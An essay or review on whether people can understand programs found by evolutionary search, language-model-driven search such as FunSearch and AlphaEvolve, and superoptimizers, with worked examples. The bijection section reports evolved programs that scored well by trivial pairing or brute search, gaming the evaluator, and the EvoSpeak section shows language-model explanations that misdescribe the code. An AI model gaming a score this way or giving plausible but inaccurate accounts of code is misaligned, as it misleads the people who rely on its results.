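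Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip, and after several thousand generations it worked. He then found that fewer than 40 of the cells mattered. Some of these had no connection through which they could pass a signal to the output, yet the circuit did worse when he held them at a fixed value. It also did worse on another part of the same chip, or when the temperature changed much. The circuit apparently relied on physical effects in the silicon that designers normally take care to exclude. Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later worked out a good deal of how it operated, but they had to take measurements on the chip because the wiring diagram was not enough.

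This doesn't show that evolved software must be incomprehensible, though people sometimes cite it as proof. A programming language defines what each operation does, and processors are built to hide the physics underneath, so an evolved program gives the same results on another machine. A patient reader can follow it step by step, and every part that influences the answer has a visible connection to it.

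Thompson's evolved circuit shows that selection rewards anything that raises the score under the test conditions, including conditions nobody thought to list. His test conditions were one chip and a narrow range of temperatures. A program that evolves on one computer could likewise come to depend on values left in memory or on a pattern in the test data. Someone who knew only what the program was meant to do would have no reason to look for such a dependence.

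### Remedies and their costs

The crudest way to keep evolved programs small is to limit their size. Many systems check each child and, if it is too large, copy its parent into the next generation instead. This favours parents whose children are often too large, so programs cluster near the limit. Depth limits produce bushy trees in which nearly every branch reaches the maximum, while limits on the number of parts produce long, stringy trees. Another method gives zero fitness to a random share of the longer-than-average programs without running them, which saves time.

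Two-objective search does not require setting a penalty for complexity. The computer treats accuracy and simplicity as separate goals and keeps each program unless another is better on one and at least as good on the other. The user then chooses from a range of programs, from short and crude to long and accurate. Lensen, Xue and Zhang (2020), in *Genetic Programming for Evolving a Front of Interpretable Models for Data Visualisation*, applied this to formulas that turn a large dataset into a two-dimensional picture. Each program consists of two trees, one for each axis, and the search trades the quality of the picture against the complexity of the trees.

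A grammar limits which programs the search can produce. A grammar for factory schedules might allow adding one waiting time to another but forbid subtracting a job's importance from a waiting time. Each part of a program then has a meaning, at least on its own. But somebody has to write the grammar, and the search can't find a good solution that the grammar excludes.

All of these have limits. Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* that each problem needs a model of some minimum complexity to reach a given accuracy. A better search can help when a simple solution exists but the search returned a complicated one. Otherwise, users must accept a less accurate program or rely on explanations of a complicated one.

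### Learning from people what is readable

Most of these remedies treat shortness as a stand-in for legibility, which x & (x-1) shows to be unreliable. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tried to replace it with something learned from people. In an online survey, 334 respondents answered eight multiple-choice questions each, 2,672 in all, about randomly generated formulas. Some questions tested whether they could simulate a formula, for instance by picking the value closest to

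```
(5a + 1) / cos(b - 3.14)     for a = 8, b = 6.28
```

The answer is about -41. Others asked how a formula behaves as one variable changes, such as whether it always has a defined value. The researchers combined the share of correct answers with the respondents' confidence and fitted a rule to the result:

```
score = 79.1 - 0.2 x (number of parts)
             - 0.5 x (number of operations)
             - 3.4 x (operations other than + - x /)
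             - 4.5 x (such operations applied directly to one another)
```

By this rule, a*b + c - d, which has seven parts and three operations, scores 76.2. The two-part sin(x) scores 74.8, so the shorter formula counts as slightly harder. The rule accounted for about half of the variation in the scores, which is decent for such a simple rule based on only 73 data points.

The researchers then ran two-objective searches on 13 datasets, using either this score or plain size as the second objective. The learned score led to more accurate formulas on the training data for almost every dataset. On unseen data, its formulas were still more accurate for most datasets, though by less. They were often a little longer but had fewer nested sines and exponentials.

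Virgolin and colleagues judged these formulas easier to read or about as easy, but nobody tested that on readers. The people in the survey had seen random formulas of at most 31 parts. The search could build formulas of up to 100 parts, although most of those it returned were much smaller. *Less is More* later called for user studies to check whether such scores have the intended effect. It also noted that, in clinical work, finding out what a user needs took several sessions.

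### Explanations by a language model

The other approach is to leave the program as it is and explain it. *EvoSpeak* (Xu, Liu and Ong, 2025) used ChatGPT 4.0 with evolved factory-scheduling rules, which decide which machine a task goes to and which task a machine takes next. EvoSpeak calls the model only before and after evolution, to save the cost of constant queries, whereas FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use a language model to write variations throughout the search. Before evolution, the model studies existing rules and writes a starting population. Afterwards, it describes the best rule in plain language.

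In simulations with ten machines and 5,000 jobs, EvoSpeak's rules did significantly better than those of ordinary genetic programming in three of six single-goal scenarios and about equally well in the others. The gains were small. At the lower workload, the average time a job spent in the factory fell from 571.0 to 564.8, about 1%. Xu and colleagues also note that the rules the model wrote for the starting population tended to be longer and more complex than random ones, even though the method is meant to aid interpretation.

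These figures don't measure the quality of the explanations. Xu and colleagues did not test whether people understood the rules better, and the sample explanation they print contains mistakes. ChatGPT describes one evolved rule as one that "optimizes routing using slack and transport times", but the rule has no term for slack, the time a job has to spare before its deadline. The explanation also omits that the rule takes the larger of transport time and processing time and then compares the result with processing time again, which has no effect. Another rule multiplies a quantity by the number of operations in the queue minus that same number, so the product is always zero. The explanation is that this rule "balances waiting time, job weight, and remaining work", with no mention of the part that is always zero.

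A reader who trusted this explanation would look for the effect of deadlines in a rule that doesn't use them. A short script could catch some of these mistakes by comparing the quantities named in an explanation with those in the rule. Stripping dead code from the rule before the language model explains it, as Banzhaf and Bakurov did with their trees, would also leave the model less to misread.

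## Can people learn from programs that a language model helped to evolve?

EvoSpeak used a language model only before and after evolution. When a language model also writes each new program during the search, the programs tend to look like code written by people. Mathematicians have learned something new from a few of these programs, in one case after several days of work on the code. Other programs were easy to read, but readers learned nothing from them.

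### Edits in place of random changes

FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, replaces the random mutations of ordinary genetic programming with edits by a language model. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe how it works. The user writes an evaluator, which scores any proposed answer, and a skeleton, which is ordinary code that stays fixed except for one function. The search changes only that function. Each round has four steps:

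1. The computer picks two earlier versions of the function, favouring those with high scores.
2. It puts them in a prompt, the worse one first, under the names "priority_v0" and "priority_v1". It then adds the opening line of an empty function called "priority_v2".
3. The language model fills in the empty function.
4. The computer runs the new version and stores it with its score, unless it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer.

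A model trained to continue text will probably treat the third function as the next improvement in a series. FunSearch's published results took about a million samples from the model. FunSearch also keeps several separate populations, called islands, so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early. Every four hours it clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

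Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe the model makes little use of the problem's context. In their view, it mainly supplies varied, syntactically correct programs with an occasional good idea, and the evaluator removes the bad programs.

DeepMind followed FunSearch with AlphaEvolve in 2025. AlphaEvolve's users usually write longer and more directive prompts than FunSearch's. According to *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026), AlphaEvolve uses a fast model to write most candidates and a stronger one for the changes that matter most. Other developers have written open versions, such as OpenEvolve.

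### Why the programs look familiar

The language model imitates human code, so the names, comments and loops it writes look familiar. The program's skeleton also looks familiar because a person wrote it.

FunSearch also favours short programs, but only among those with the same score on every test input. It groups these programs together and picks the shorter ones in each group more often. A longer program that does slightly better on one input goes into a different group, so it is not penalised for being longer than the programs it beat. The rule therefore discourages code that does nothing, but it allows extra code that brings a small gain.

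Programs can still become bloated when a language model evolves them. In *DiSciPLE*, Mall, Phoo and colleagues (2025) used a language model for both crossover and mutation to evolve programs that estimate quantities such as population density from satellite images. They report that repeated rounds produced large programs with many redundancies, so they added a step that removes unneeded code from each new program. Each program returns a list of quantities, which a weighted sum turns into an estimate. The added step first removes every calculation that doesn't feed into that list. It then drops any quantity whose weight is less than about 5% of the largest, along with the code that served only the dropped quantities.

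### What readers found in the cap-set programs

A cap set is a collection of vectors, here lists of the numbers 0, 1 and 2, in which no three different vectors add up to all zeros. Addition wraps around, so 3 counts as 0. For vectors of length two, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Including (0,2) would break the rule, because (0,0) + (0,1) + (0,2) = (0,3), which counts as (0,0). Mathematicians want to find the largest cap set for each vector length, and they know its exact size only up to length six.

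FunSearch's skeleton for this problem starts with an empty collection and keeps adding the vector with the highest priority that doesn't complete a forbidden triple. The search changes the function that sets the priorities. A simple choice would be:

```
priority = -(number of 2s in the vector)
```

The skeleton would then take every vector without a 2, after which no other vector can be added. For length eight, that gives 2^8 = 256 of the 3^8 = 6,561 vectors. FunSearch found a function that gives 512, more than any previously found.

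The researchers noticed in the program's code that a vector's priority depends on whether the same number appears at equal distances from its two ends. They simplified the program by hand into an explicit description of the set of 512 vectors, but this did not explain the set's size. In *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026), Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues write that they still have no satisfying explanation of why the set is so large, and that there may not be one. Jordan Ellenberg had also worked on FunSearch.

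The researchers learned more from a program for admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. The program built a set of vectors with twelve numbers each, seven of them nonzero. Its code treated the twelve positions as four groups of three: positions 0, 4 and 8, then 1, 5 and 9, and so on. The researchers checked the set and found that rotating the numbers within any group left it unchanged. They then restricted FunSearch to sets with this kind of symmetry. There are far fewer of these, so the search could handle longer vectors.

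This led to a better bound on how fast cap sets grow. The largest cap set for vectors of length n grows roughly like C^n, where C is an unknown number no greater than 2.756. The first admissible set raised the proven minimum for C from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the symmetric ones raised it to 2.2202. The researchers noticed one regularity in the code, tested it on the output and used it to narrow the search, without needing to understand the whole program. The pattern would have been much harder to see in the set itself, which is a list of 792 vectors.

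Romera-Paredes and colleagues also identified a strategy by reading several evolved programs that pack items into boxes as the items arrive. Suppose an item of size 30 arrives and two open boxes have 40 and 70 units of space left. A standard rule, best fit, picks the fuller box and leaves a gap of 10 that may never be filled. The evolved rules use the fuller box only if the gap would be very small, and otherwise usually choose a roomier one. On simulated sequences of 100,000 items, the evolved rule used 0.03% more boxes than a theoretical minimum, while best fit used 3.79% more. The researchers added the explanatory comments in their published example by hand.

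### Several days with a long program

Ellenberg and colleagues give an unusually full account of how people came to understand an evolved program. They studied permutations, the possible orderings of a list. In a ranking called the Bruhat order, one ordering lies below another if a series of swaps leads from the first to the second and each swap makes the list more out of order. Sometimes the orderings between a lower and an upper one form a hypercube, meaning that each corresponds to one set of answers to independent yes-or-no questions. The number of questions is the hypercube's dimension. For lists of four items, one hypercube has dimension four and contains 16 of the 24 orderings.

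The researchers looked for pairs of orderings with a high d-invariant, a related quantity that a computer can calculate quickly. Their best construction by hand scored 2n - 4 for lists of even length n and 2n - 5 for odd n. They first ran FunSearch with a cheap language model and asked for short code. Within half an hour, FunSearch found programs that scored close to 2n. One of them returned three orderings instead of the two requested, and the evaluator ignored the third. The function kept the name "priority" from earlier problems, although it had nothing to do with priorities. After reading the code, the researchers changed one starting value by hand and got a program that appeared to score 2n - 5 for every n.

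They then ran AlphaEvolve inside DeepMind, scoring each program on every length from 10 to 50. In the prompt, they gave their best result as a hint and asked for a general construction instead of a search. Overnight, AlphaEvolve found a program whose score grew faster than any fixed multiple of n. The run tested 3,000 to 5,000 programs, and the model usage would have cost about $70 at public prices.

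The program was long, and most of it did no useful work. It contained one search routine that the researchers believe almost never ran, and another that searched many constructions but always ended with the same one. This may be partly because the prompt no longer asked for short code. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, notes for a public lecture, Williamson (2026), one of the five mathematicians, calls the next step "decompiling" the program into something with human meaning. This step took several days.

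The researchers first noticed that doubling the length of the list turned a score s into 2s + n, where n was the old length. They then inspected the code, found the small part that did the work, and simplified it for lengths that are powers of two. For eight items, the lower ordering comes from writing each position in binary and reversing the digits:

```
position    0    1    2    3    4    5    6    7
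binary     000  001  010  011  100  101  110  111
reversed   000  100  010  110  001  101  011  111
item        0    4    2    6    1    5    3    7
```

The upper ordering is the same list backwards. The researchers already had this pair for eight items but had not noticed the pattern until they saw a program that produced it for longer lists. The scores suggest why eight items gave them no hint. If n is 2^m, the new construction scores m x 2^(m-1):

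| Items | Score by hand, 2n - 4 | Score of the evolved construction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 16 | 28 | 32 |
| 32 | 60 | 80 |
| 64 | 124 | 192 |

The scores were evidence only for the lengths the researchers had tested. For 8 and 16 items, a polynomial associated with the pair had the form it would have for a hypercube, so they guessed that the construction always gives a hypercube, although the search had been maximizing something else. To prove it, they worked out exactly which orderings lie between the two in the pair. These orderings spread the items evenly in a sense already known from Monte Carlo integration, which estimates quantities by sampling. The researchers searched AlphaEvolve's logs for signs that it had drawn on that field and found none, though they found references to reversing binary digits.

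AlphaEvolve found the construction, but the mathematicians chose the question, wrote the evaluator and the hints, separated the working code from the rest, recognized the pattern, guessed what it meant and proved it. Other mathematicians can now work from the construction without reading the program. *Hypercube Richardson varieties from magic words* (2026) gives a new proof that these sets of orderings are hypercubes.

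AlphaEvolve's scoring nearly hid the pattern. Some earlier programs in the run had computed the same pair of orderings for powers of two, but they did badly on other lengths, and the successful program did not descend from them. AlphaEvolve later produced a program that used the same idea and worked adequately for every length.

### Readable programs that teach nothing

A bijection is a rule that pairs the members of two sets one to one, with none left over. It proves that the sets are the same size, and mathematicians prefer bijections that also show why. In *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard*, Brown, He and colleagues (2025) used OpenEvolve on three problems about Dyck paths, which are staircase paths that never cross a diagonal line. OpenEvolve recovered one known bijection after 60 rounds. The program came with a description of more than 600 words, including a sketch of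 why the rule can be reversed. OpenEvolve failed to find a second known bijection, which GPT-5 had found when asked directly. OpenEvolve also failed on the third problem, which is still open.

Some programs scored well by cheating. They listed both sets in full and paired the first member with the first, the second with the second, and so on. This is a correct bijection and the code is easy to follow, but the same trick works for any two sets of equal size, so a reader learns nothing about either of them. On the open problem, one program got an almost perfect score by searching through the paths until it found one with the required property.

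Brown and colleagues asked a language model to give low marks to programs that were convoluted or arbitrary, and to check whether each program did what its description claimed. When the model marked the same program repeatedly, the marks covered the whole possible range. They concluded that a language model would be more useful for filtering out cheating programs than for scoring. The formula that Virgolin and colleagues fitted to people's answers is crude, but it always gives the same program the same score.

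In a related attempt to find objects that a given formula counts, the programs often had long descriptions with elaborate definitions. These looked promising until someone tried to construct an example and found them ill-defined or nonsensical.

The programs also differed more in their text than in what they did. On the first problem, 73 programs computed only 26 different rules, and some that computed the same rule looked very different. Someone who read all 73 would spend much of their time on differences that didn't change what the programs computed.

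*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) includes seven OpenEvolve programs exactly as the system produced them. The task is to put as many 1s as possible in a grid of 0s and 1s so that no three rows and three columns meet only in 1s. Two programs do little more than print a grid stored in the code. Two others build the grid, or its starting point, from a row pattern that shifts sideways, so a reader can see some structure in the answer. The other three repeatedly remove some 1s at random and put others back. A reader can follow that procedure and still not know why the final grid has so many 1s, which is the gap Lipton described between understanding a procedure and understanding its result.

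In 2025, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. According to Brown and colleagues, it often matched the best known result and sometimes improved on it. Some of the programs it evolved searched for a construction instead of describing one, so reading them doesn't reveal the construction. Ellenberg and colleagues say that when AlphaEvolve and similar systems make small improvements on known results, the improvements are usually hard to interpret.

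### Successes chosen for publication

Success rates vary greatly between problems. Only four of 140 FunSearch runs found the cap set of 512 vectors. About 60% of the runs on admissible sets found the one with twelve positions, and every run on box packing beat the standard rules. Williamson says that AlphaEvolve succeeded on the hypercube but does less well on many other problems.

The programs that people learned from are therefore a selected group. Most were short, all were for problems where a computer can score solutions quickly, and they were published because they worked. The readers were experts who had often posed the problem themselves. None of these studies picked programs at random from a run and tested whether experts could explain them.

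Ellenberg and colleagues think the readability of their hypercube program, the large improvement it made and the proof it led to for lists of unlimited length are probably connected. If a problem has a simple solution, a short piece of code can express it and a person has a chance of recognizing it. That would make the program a poor guide to tasks without a simple solution. FunSearch also works best when the user can isolate one small function to evolve, so its successes are weak evidence about programs with thousands of lines.

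Google has used AlphaEvolve's code in its own systems. In their survey, Peran and colleagues mention a rule for Borg, which assigns jobs to Google's computers, and a 23% speedup of a core routine used to train Gemini models. They point out that outsiders can't reproduce these results because the infrastructure is private, and they don't describe how engineers checked the code.

Checking a cap set is much easier than checking a scheduling rule. Any two vectors determine the only third one that could complete a forbidden triple, so a computer can verify the set of 512 by checking 130,816 pairs. A scheduling rule has to handle jobs that have not arrived yet, and tests on past jobs may miss an unusual case. Reading the code can help an engineer predict how the rule will behave in such cases. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that ordinary code is easier to deploy than a neural network, partly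 because networks are hard to check against a design.

### Following a run

So far, people have mostly read programs after the search ended. Liang, He and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMaestro*, studied whether experts could follow a run and redirect it. They first showed eight engineers and researchers a finished run of 50 programs in the interface of ShinkaEvolve, another open system. Participants found the amount of information overwhelming, and one complained that "none of it helps me understand." They wanted to know the idea behind each program. On finding the model's short descriptions of its edits, two participants called them the most helpful information on the screen.

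EvoMaestro displays the programs as a tree, groups those with similar ideas, and lets the user ask a language model to explain the code. The user can also suggest a change, merge two programs, or stop a program from having descendants. Twelve people used both the EvoMaestro and ShinkaEvolve interfaces and rated how well each helped them understand the run. The median rating was 6 out of 7 for EvoMaestro and 5 for ShinkaEvolve, and participants reported a lower mental workload with EvoMaestro. These ratings are the participants' own judgments, not tests of their understanding. Three of the twelve had also taken part in the earlier interviews.

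One of the researchers used EvoMaestro for about 16 hours over a week to evolve a program for routing traffic between computers. He noticed that the best program took at most 20 of the 50 seconds allowed, and told the system to make it keep searching until just before the limit. The score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500. Merging the best program with another that used a complementary method raised the score to 45,000, and the final best was 45,800. He wrote no code himself and relied heavily on the model's explanations of what the programs did.

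Liang and colleagues warn that such explanations can be plausible and wrong, as EvoSpeak's were, and that experts may miss errors outside their own field. The tree in this demonstration had just over 200 programs, and they have not shown that the interface would work for thousands.

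## Can people explain the shortest and fastest code that machines find?

A language model wrote AlphaEvolve's hypercube program, so the mathematicians who studied it were reading code in a familiar style. A superoptimizer has no human code to imitate and ranks programs only by length or speed. People have still explained most of the best-known short programs that superoptimizers found, often in a paragraph or less, but explanations of longer code are much rarer.

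### Propose, test, prove

A superoptimizer proposes a sequence of instructions and runs it on a few inputs. If the outputs are right, it tries to prove that they would be right on every input. The tests come first because they are fast. An early version of Massalin's program worked out a logical formula for each candidate and checked about 40 candidates a second. When he ran the candidates on test inputs instead, the rate rose to 50,000 a second.

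One of Massalin's tasks was the sign function, which returns 1 for a positive number, -1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The first three test inputs were -1000, 0 and 456, which rule out any program that always gives the same answer or returns its input unchanged. Candidates that passed also had to be right on every number from -1024 to 1024. Massalin inspected the few survivors by hand and reported finding no wrong ones so far.

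Trying every sequence in order of length soon takes too long. Suppose there are 50 possible instructions, counting each choice of inputs separately:

```
4 instructions:  50^4 =      6,250,000 programs    about 2 minutes
5 instructions:  50^5 =    312,500,000 programs    about 1.7 hours
6 instructions:  50^6 = 15,625,000,000 programs    about 3.6 days
```

Massalin's program skipped any sequence with an obviously wasteful part, such as copying the same value twice, and could reach sequences of 12 instructions in several hours. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2013) note in *Stochastic Superoptimization* that he also had to limit the search to 10 to 15 kinds of instruction.

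Most later tools replace manual inspection with an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. They use the solver to search for an input on which the old and new code give different results. If it finds one, the tool rejects the new code and adds that input to its tests. If it proves that none exists, the two pieces of code are equivalent. This works for short code without loops, where each result is a fixed formula of the input's bits, but no method can decide equivalence for all programs.

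### The sign of a number in four instructions

Massalin's C compiler turned the sign function into nine instructions. He thought that most programmers would need eight, using comparisons and jumps, and that clever ones could manage with six. For the Motorola 68020, a processor in the 68000 family, his superoptimizer found a program with four instructions and no jumps:

```
add.l   d0,d0     d0 = d0 + d0
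subx.l  d1,d1     d1 = d1 - d1 - carry
negx.l  d0        d0 = 0 - d0 - carry
addx.l  d1,d1     d1 = d1 + d1 + carry
```

Here d0 and d1 are registers, storage places inside the processor. The input x starts in d0 and the answer ends in d1. The carry is a bit that records whether the last addition ran over 32 binary digits or the last subtraction had to borrow. A negative number has a 1 as its leftmost binary digit, so doubling it moves that 1 into the carry.

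| After this instruction | x = -1 | x = 0 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| add.l d0,d0 | d0 = -2, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = 2, carry 0 |
| subx.l d1,d1 | d1 = -1, carry 1 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = 0, carry 0 |
| negx.l d0 | d0 = 1, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = -2, carry 1 |
| addx.l d1,d1 | d1 = -1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 1 |

The second instruction subtracts both d1 and the carry from d1, so the earlier value of d1 cancels out, leaving -1 if x is negative and 0 otherwise. The third instruction matters only for its effect on the carry, which becomes 1 if x is not zero, because subtracting a nonzero number from zero requires a borrow. The last instruction doubles d1 and adds the carry, which gives -2 + 1 = -1 if x is negative, 0 + 0 = 0 if x is zero and 0 + 1 = 1 if x is positive.

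Massalin printed an explanation much like this one, but it doesn't cover the lowest 32-bit number, -2,147,483,648. He wrote that the third instruction sets the carry "if and only if d0 was nonzero". Doubling this number leaves zero in d0, so by that account the carry should be 0 and the answer -2. The program still returns -1, because the second instruction leaves the carry at 1 and the third has to borrow to subtract it. If a programmer relied on the printed explanation and inserted an instruction between the second and third to clear the carry, the program would still pass all of Massalin's tests but would give -2 for that one input. In a University of Arizona course handout, the comment on the second instruction wrongly implies that a negative input sets d1 to 1, though the handout's table correctly shows -1.

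Some of the superoptimizer's tricks recur, which helps readers. The first two instructions of the sign program also appear in its program for absolute values, and its minimum and maximum programs share a sequence that picks one of two values. Massalin hoped to compile a list of these idioms. A reader who knew the list could read the sign program as two chunks instead of four steps.

Other results can be explained with school algebra. Some machines store a two-digit number with four bits for each digit, so 42 becomes 0100 0010, which is 66 in ordinary binary. The obvious way to convert it is to multiply the left digit by 10 and add the right one. The superoptimizer's program instead clears the right digit to get 64, divides that by 8, and subtracts the resulting 8 from 66 three times to get 42. This works for any digits H and L because the stored number is 16H + L, and subtracting 6H leaves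 10H + L.

Massalin thought the tool was most useful for small pieces of a program whose overall logic a programmer had written, because that logic made the program maintainable.

### Searching at random or with a solver

Schkufza and colleagues built STOKE to find longer programs than exhaustive search could reach. It starts with up to 50 random instructions and makes random changes, such as replacing an instruction or swapping two. It scores each version by the number of wrong output bits on 32 tests. It always keeps a change that improves the score and sometimes keeps one that makes it worse, so the search doesn't get stuck. Once STOKE has a correct program, another search makes that program faster, and a solver checks the result against the original.

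A random search of this kind needs partly correct programs to score better than useless ones. A function that rounds up to the next power of two returns a number with a single 1 bit, so a program that always returns zero gets only one bit wrong per test. STOKE couldn't find this function from a random start.

STOKE's best-known success is a step in Montgomery multiplication, a method for arithmetic on large numbers in cryptography. STOKE's version was 16 lines shorter and 1.6 times as fast as the code from the gcc compiler at its highest optimization setting, and slightly faster than code that experts wrote by hand. A compiler would have trouble finding this version because no series of small improvements leads to it from gcc's code, but it isn't hard to explain. The compiler's code does four multiplications and combines the results, while STOKE's uses one instruction that multiplies two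 64-bit numbers and keeps all 128 bits of the result. One line copies a register onto itself, which looks like dead code but is necessary because it also clears the upper half of the register.

The faster code can even be the plainer of the two. *Hacker's Delight* has this formula for a function that turns a into b, b into c, and c into a:

```
((-(x == c)) & (a ^ c)) ^ ((-(x == a)) & (b ^ c)) ^ c
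```

The symbol ^ means exclusive or, which writes a 1 in each binary column where two numbers differ. The formula avoids jumps on processors that have no instruction for copying a value only if a condition holds. Modern processors have one, but gcc translated the formula literally. STOKE found a five-instruction version that sets the result to c, changes it to a if x equals c, and changes it to b if x equals a. For the power-of-two test, STOKE found code that uses an instruction for counting the 1s in a binary number. This code is easier to explain than x & (x-1) because a power of two has exactly one 1 in binary.

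A third kind of tool uses the solver to build the new code as well as check it. Souper, which Sasnauskas, Chen and colleagues (2017) describe in *A Synthesizing Superoptimizer*, takes fragments from programs during compilation. It uses the solver to connect a stock of instructions so that they give the right result on one input, then checks whether they give a wrong result on any other. It first looks for a replacement that needs no new instructions, then one that needs a single instruction, and so on. For example, if a function sets x to 3z and y to z when some condition holds, sets both to 2z otherwise, and returns x + y, Souper replaces all of this with z shifted two binary places to the left, which is 4z. Minotaur, a later tool, applies solver-based search to vector instructions, which perform one operation on several numbers at once.

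These proofs hold only if the solver and the tool's description of each instruction are correct. Sasnauskas and colleagues traced one misbehaving program to a wrong answer from the solver. Souper also broke some programs that relied on operations the C language leaves undefined, because Souper treats any result of such an operation as acceptable.

### A shortcut in sorting

DeepMind's AlphaDev learned by trial and reward to build short sorting routines one instruction at a time. For three numbers, it found a routine of 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version the researchers had. Once B and C are in order, with B no larger than C, the human version finds the smallest of A, B and C. AlphaDev's finds only the smaller of A and B, because C cannot be smaller than B. The researchers called this the swap move. A related shortcut, the copy move, drops an unnecessary value from a comparison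 in a routine for eight numbers.

The explanation takes one sentence but depends on a comparison earlier in the code. Someone who read only the later instruction could easily think the programmer had forgotten C.

The researchers translated the routines for three, four and five numbers from assembly into C++, and the maintainers of libc++, a widely used standard library, accepted them. According to *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, the 2023 paper on AlphaDev, this was the first change to those routines in over a decade. For five numbers, the researchers chose a routine one instruction longer than AlphaDev's shortest because it led to more efficient C++. The new code was up to 70% faster on sequences of five and about 1.7% faster on sequences of more than 250,000. The paper attributes the speedup to both the swap move and the absence of jumps. Saving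 a few instructions can hardly explain a 70% gain, so most of it probably came from removing jumps, which programmers already knew how to do.

A month after the AlphaDev paper appeared, Neri (2023) published *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, which presented a plain C++ routine for sorting three numbers. Compilers turned it into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, but in Neri's timing AlphaDev's routine took about 6% longer. He didn't claim his version was original because somebody had very likely written it before. AlphaDev's routines can still be useful inside larger programs. In tests for *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025), merge sort ran faster at every size from 10,000 to a million items when it used the routines for groups of six to eight items. Most of the routines that accept groups of varying size made no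 significant difference.

### Algorithms in the form of tables

Machine-found methods for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, are much harder to explain. The school method needs eight multiplications for two 2-by-2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that seven are enough, and applying his method twice gives 49 for 4-by-4 matrices. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor found a method that needs 47, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 multiplications that works for complex numbers.

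Each multiplication in such a method multiplies a weighted sum of entries from one matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the other, and every entry of the answer is a weighted sum of these products. The whole algorithm is therefore a table of weights. With 48 multiplications, the table has 48 x (16 + 16 + 16) = 2,304 weights, many of them zero. A computer can verify the table by checking 4,096 equations, and a patient person could use it to multiply two matrices by hand. In Lipton's terms, a person can simulate the method but not decompose it, because a single weight has no meaning on its own.

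Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic later changed the coordinates of the 48-multiplication table in a way that keeps the method valid, and obtained a version whose weights are all ordinary fractions. That version is more useful, but it doesn't explain why 48 multiplications are enough, because it is a transformation of the machine's table.

An explanation may take a long time, even when a person found the method. Strassen's seven products looked as if they had come from nowhere. In 2017, 48 years after he published them, Joshua Grochow and Cristopher Moore published a short, transparent derivation based on the symmetry of an equilateral triangle. Their approach extends to larger matrices but doesn't give the best methods for them.

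### Turning one rewrite into a rule

Compilers contain large collections of peephole rules, each of which replaces a few instructions with more efficient ones. A superoptimizer finds single instances, with particular constants, and somebody has to work out the general rule. In *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers*, Lopes and Regehr (2018) argued that compiler developers should write these rules in a dedicated language, with the conditions under which they hold, so that people can read them and tools can check them. Microsoft engineers generalized results from the superoptimizer Souper by hand. They extracted 15,846 distinct fragments from the Windows kernel, and Souper found more efficient code for 935 of them. The engineers chose 40 that occurred often and that the compiler couldn't already improve.

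Sasnauskas and colleagues explain several of these rewrites in a sentence each. One fragment multiplied a number by 2,654,435,761 and checked whether the result was odd. Multiplying by an odd constant like this one doesn't change whether a number is odd, so the multiplication is unnecessary.

Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*, use a language model for this step. One of their examples begins with a rewrite that seems arbitrary:

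```
((x ^ 173) & 94) ^ 57   becomes   (x & 94) ^ 53
```

The general rule replaces 173, 94 and 57 with any constants C1, C2 and C3, and the new constant is (C1 & C2) ^ C3. Here 173 & 94 is 12, and 12 ^ 57 gives the new constant, 53. The rule holds because & distributes over ^, much as multiplication distributes over addition.

To generalize a rewrite, the LPG system replaces constants with symbols, then replaces fixed expressions, loosens the conditions and extends the rule to numbers of other sizes. A separate tool checks each candidate for correctness, and another estimates whether it saves time. LPG generalized 90 of 102 rewrites. Of the 81 that involve only whole numbers, it generalized 74, compared with 35 for Hydra, an earlier tool that searches without a language model.

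A maintainer of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, wrote of one rewrite, "I don't know how to generalize this specific fold." The original code takes the last six bits of -x, a number V between 0 and 63. It negates V as a 64-bit number, shifts the result right by 8 places and combines the shifted and unshifted versions, putting a 1 wherever either has one. The short version returns -1 if any of the last six bits of x is 1, and 0 otherwise.

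If V is not zero, all but the last six bits of -V must be 1s. The shift moves some of those 1s down to cover the last six places, so the combination is all 1s, which is how a computer stores -1. LPG's rule allows any shift from 6 to 58 here. A smaller shift could leave a gap at the right-hand end, and a larger one would bring down too few 1s to cover all six places. The shift only needs to cover those places, so the 8 in the original was arbitrary. An LLVM maintainer agreed that the rule was correct and general.

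A general rule is a good way to explain a short fragment of code. It leaves out accidental details and states when the trick works, which is what someone needs to change the code safely. However, Liao and colleagues tested whether each rule was correct and covered more cases, not whether people understood it.

There may also be more rules than a person can learn. Most of LLVM's peephole rules are in one part of its code, which Lopes and Regehr put at 30,000 lines in 2018 and Liao and colleagues put at over 50,000 in 2026. Rules can also interact, and some undo one another. When Souper ran automatically on LLVM's own source code, it found about 7,900 distinct improvements and applied them 85,000 times. The resulting compiler was 4.4% smaller but about 2% slower. Sasnauskas and colleagues did not know why it was slower, even though Souper had only replaced calculations with constants in that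 run.

### Loops and longer programs

Most of these successes are in code without loops. STOKE can improve the instructions inside a loop, but not the loop as a whole. In one test it sped up the body of a loop that doubles every number in a list, but unlike gcc, it couldn't move a repeated memory access out of the loop, and its code was slower than gcc's.

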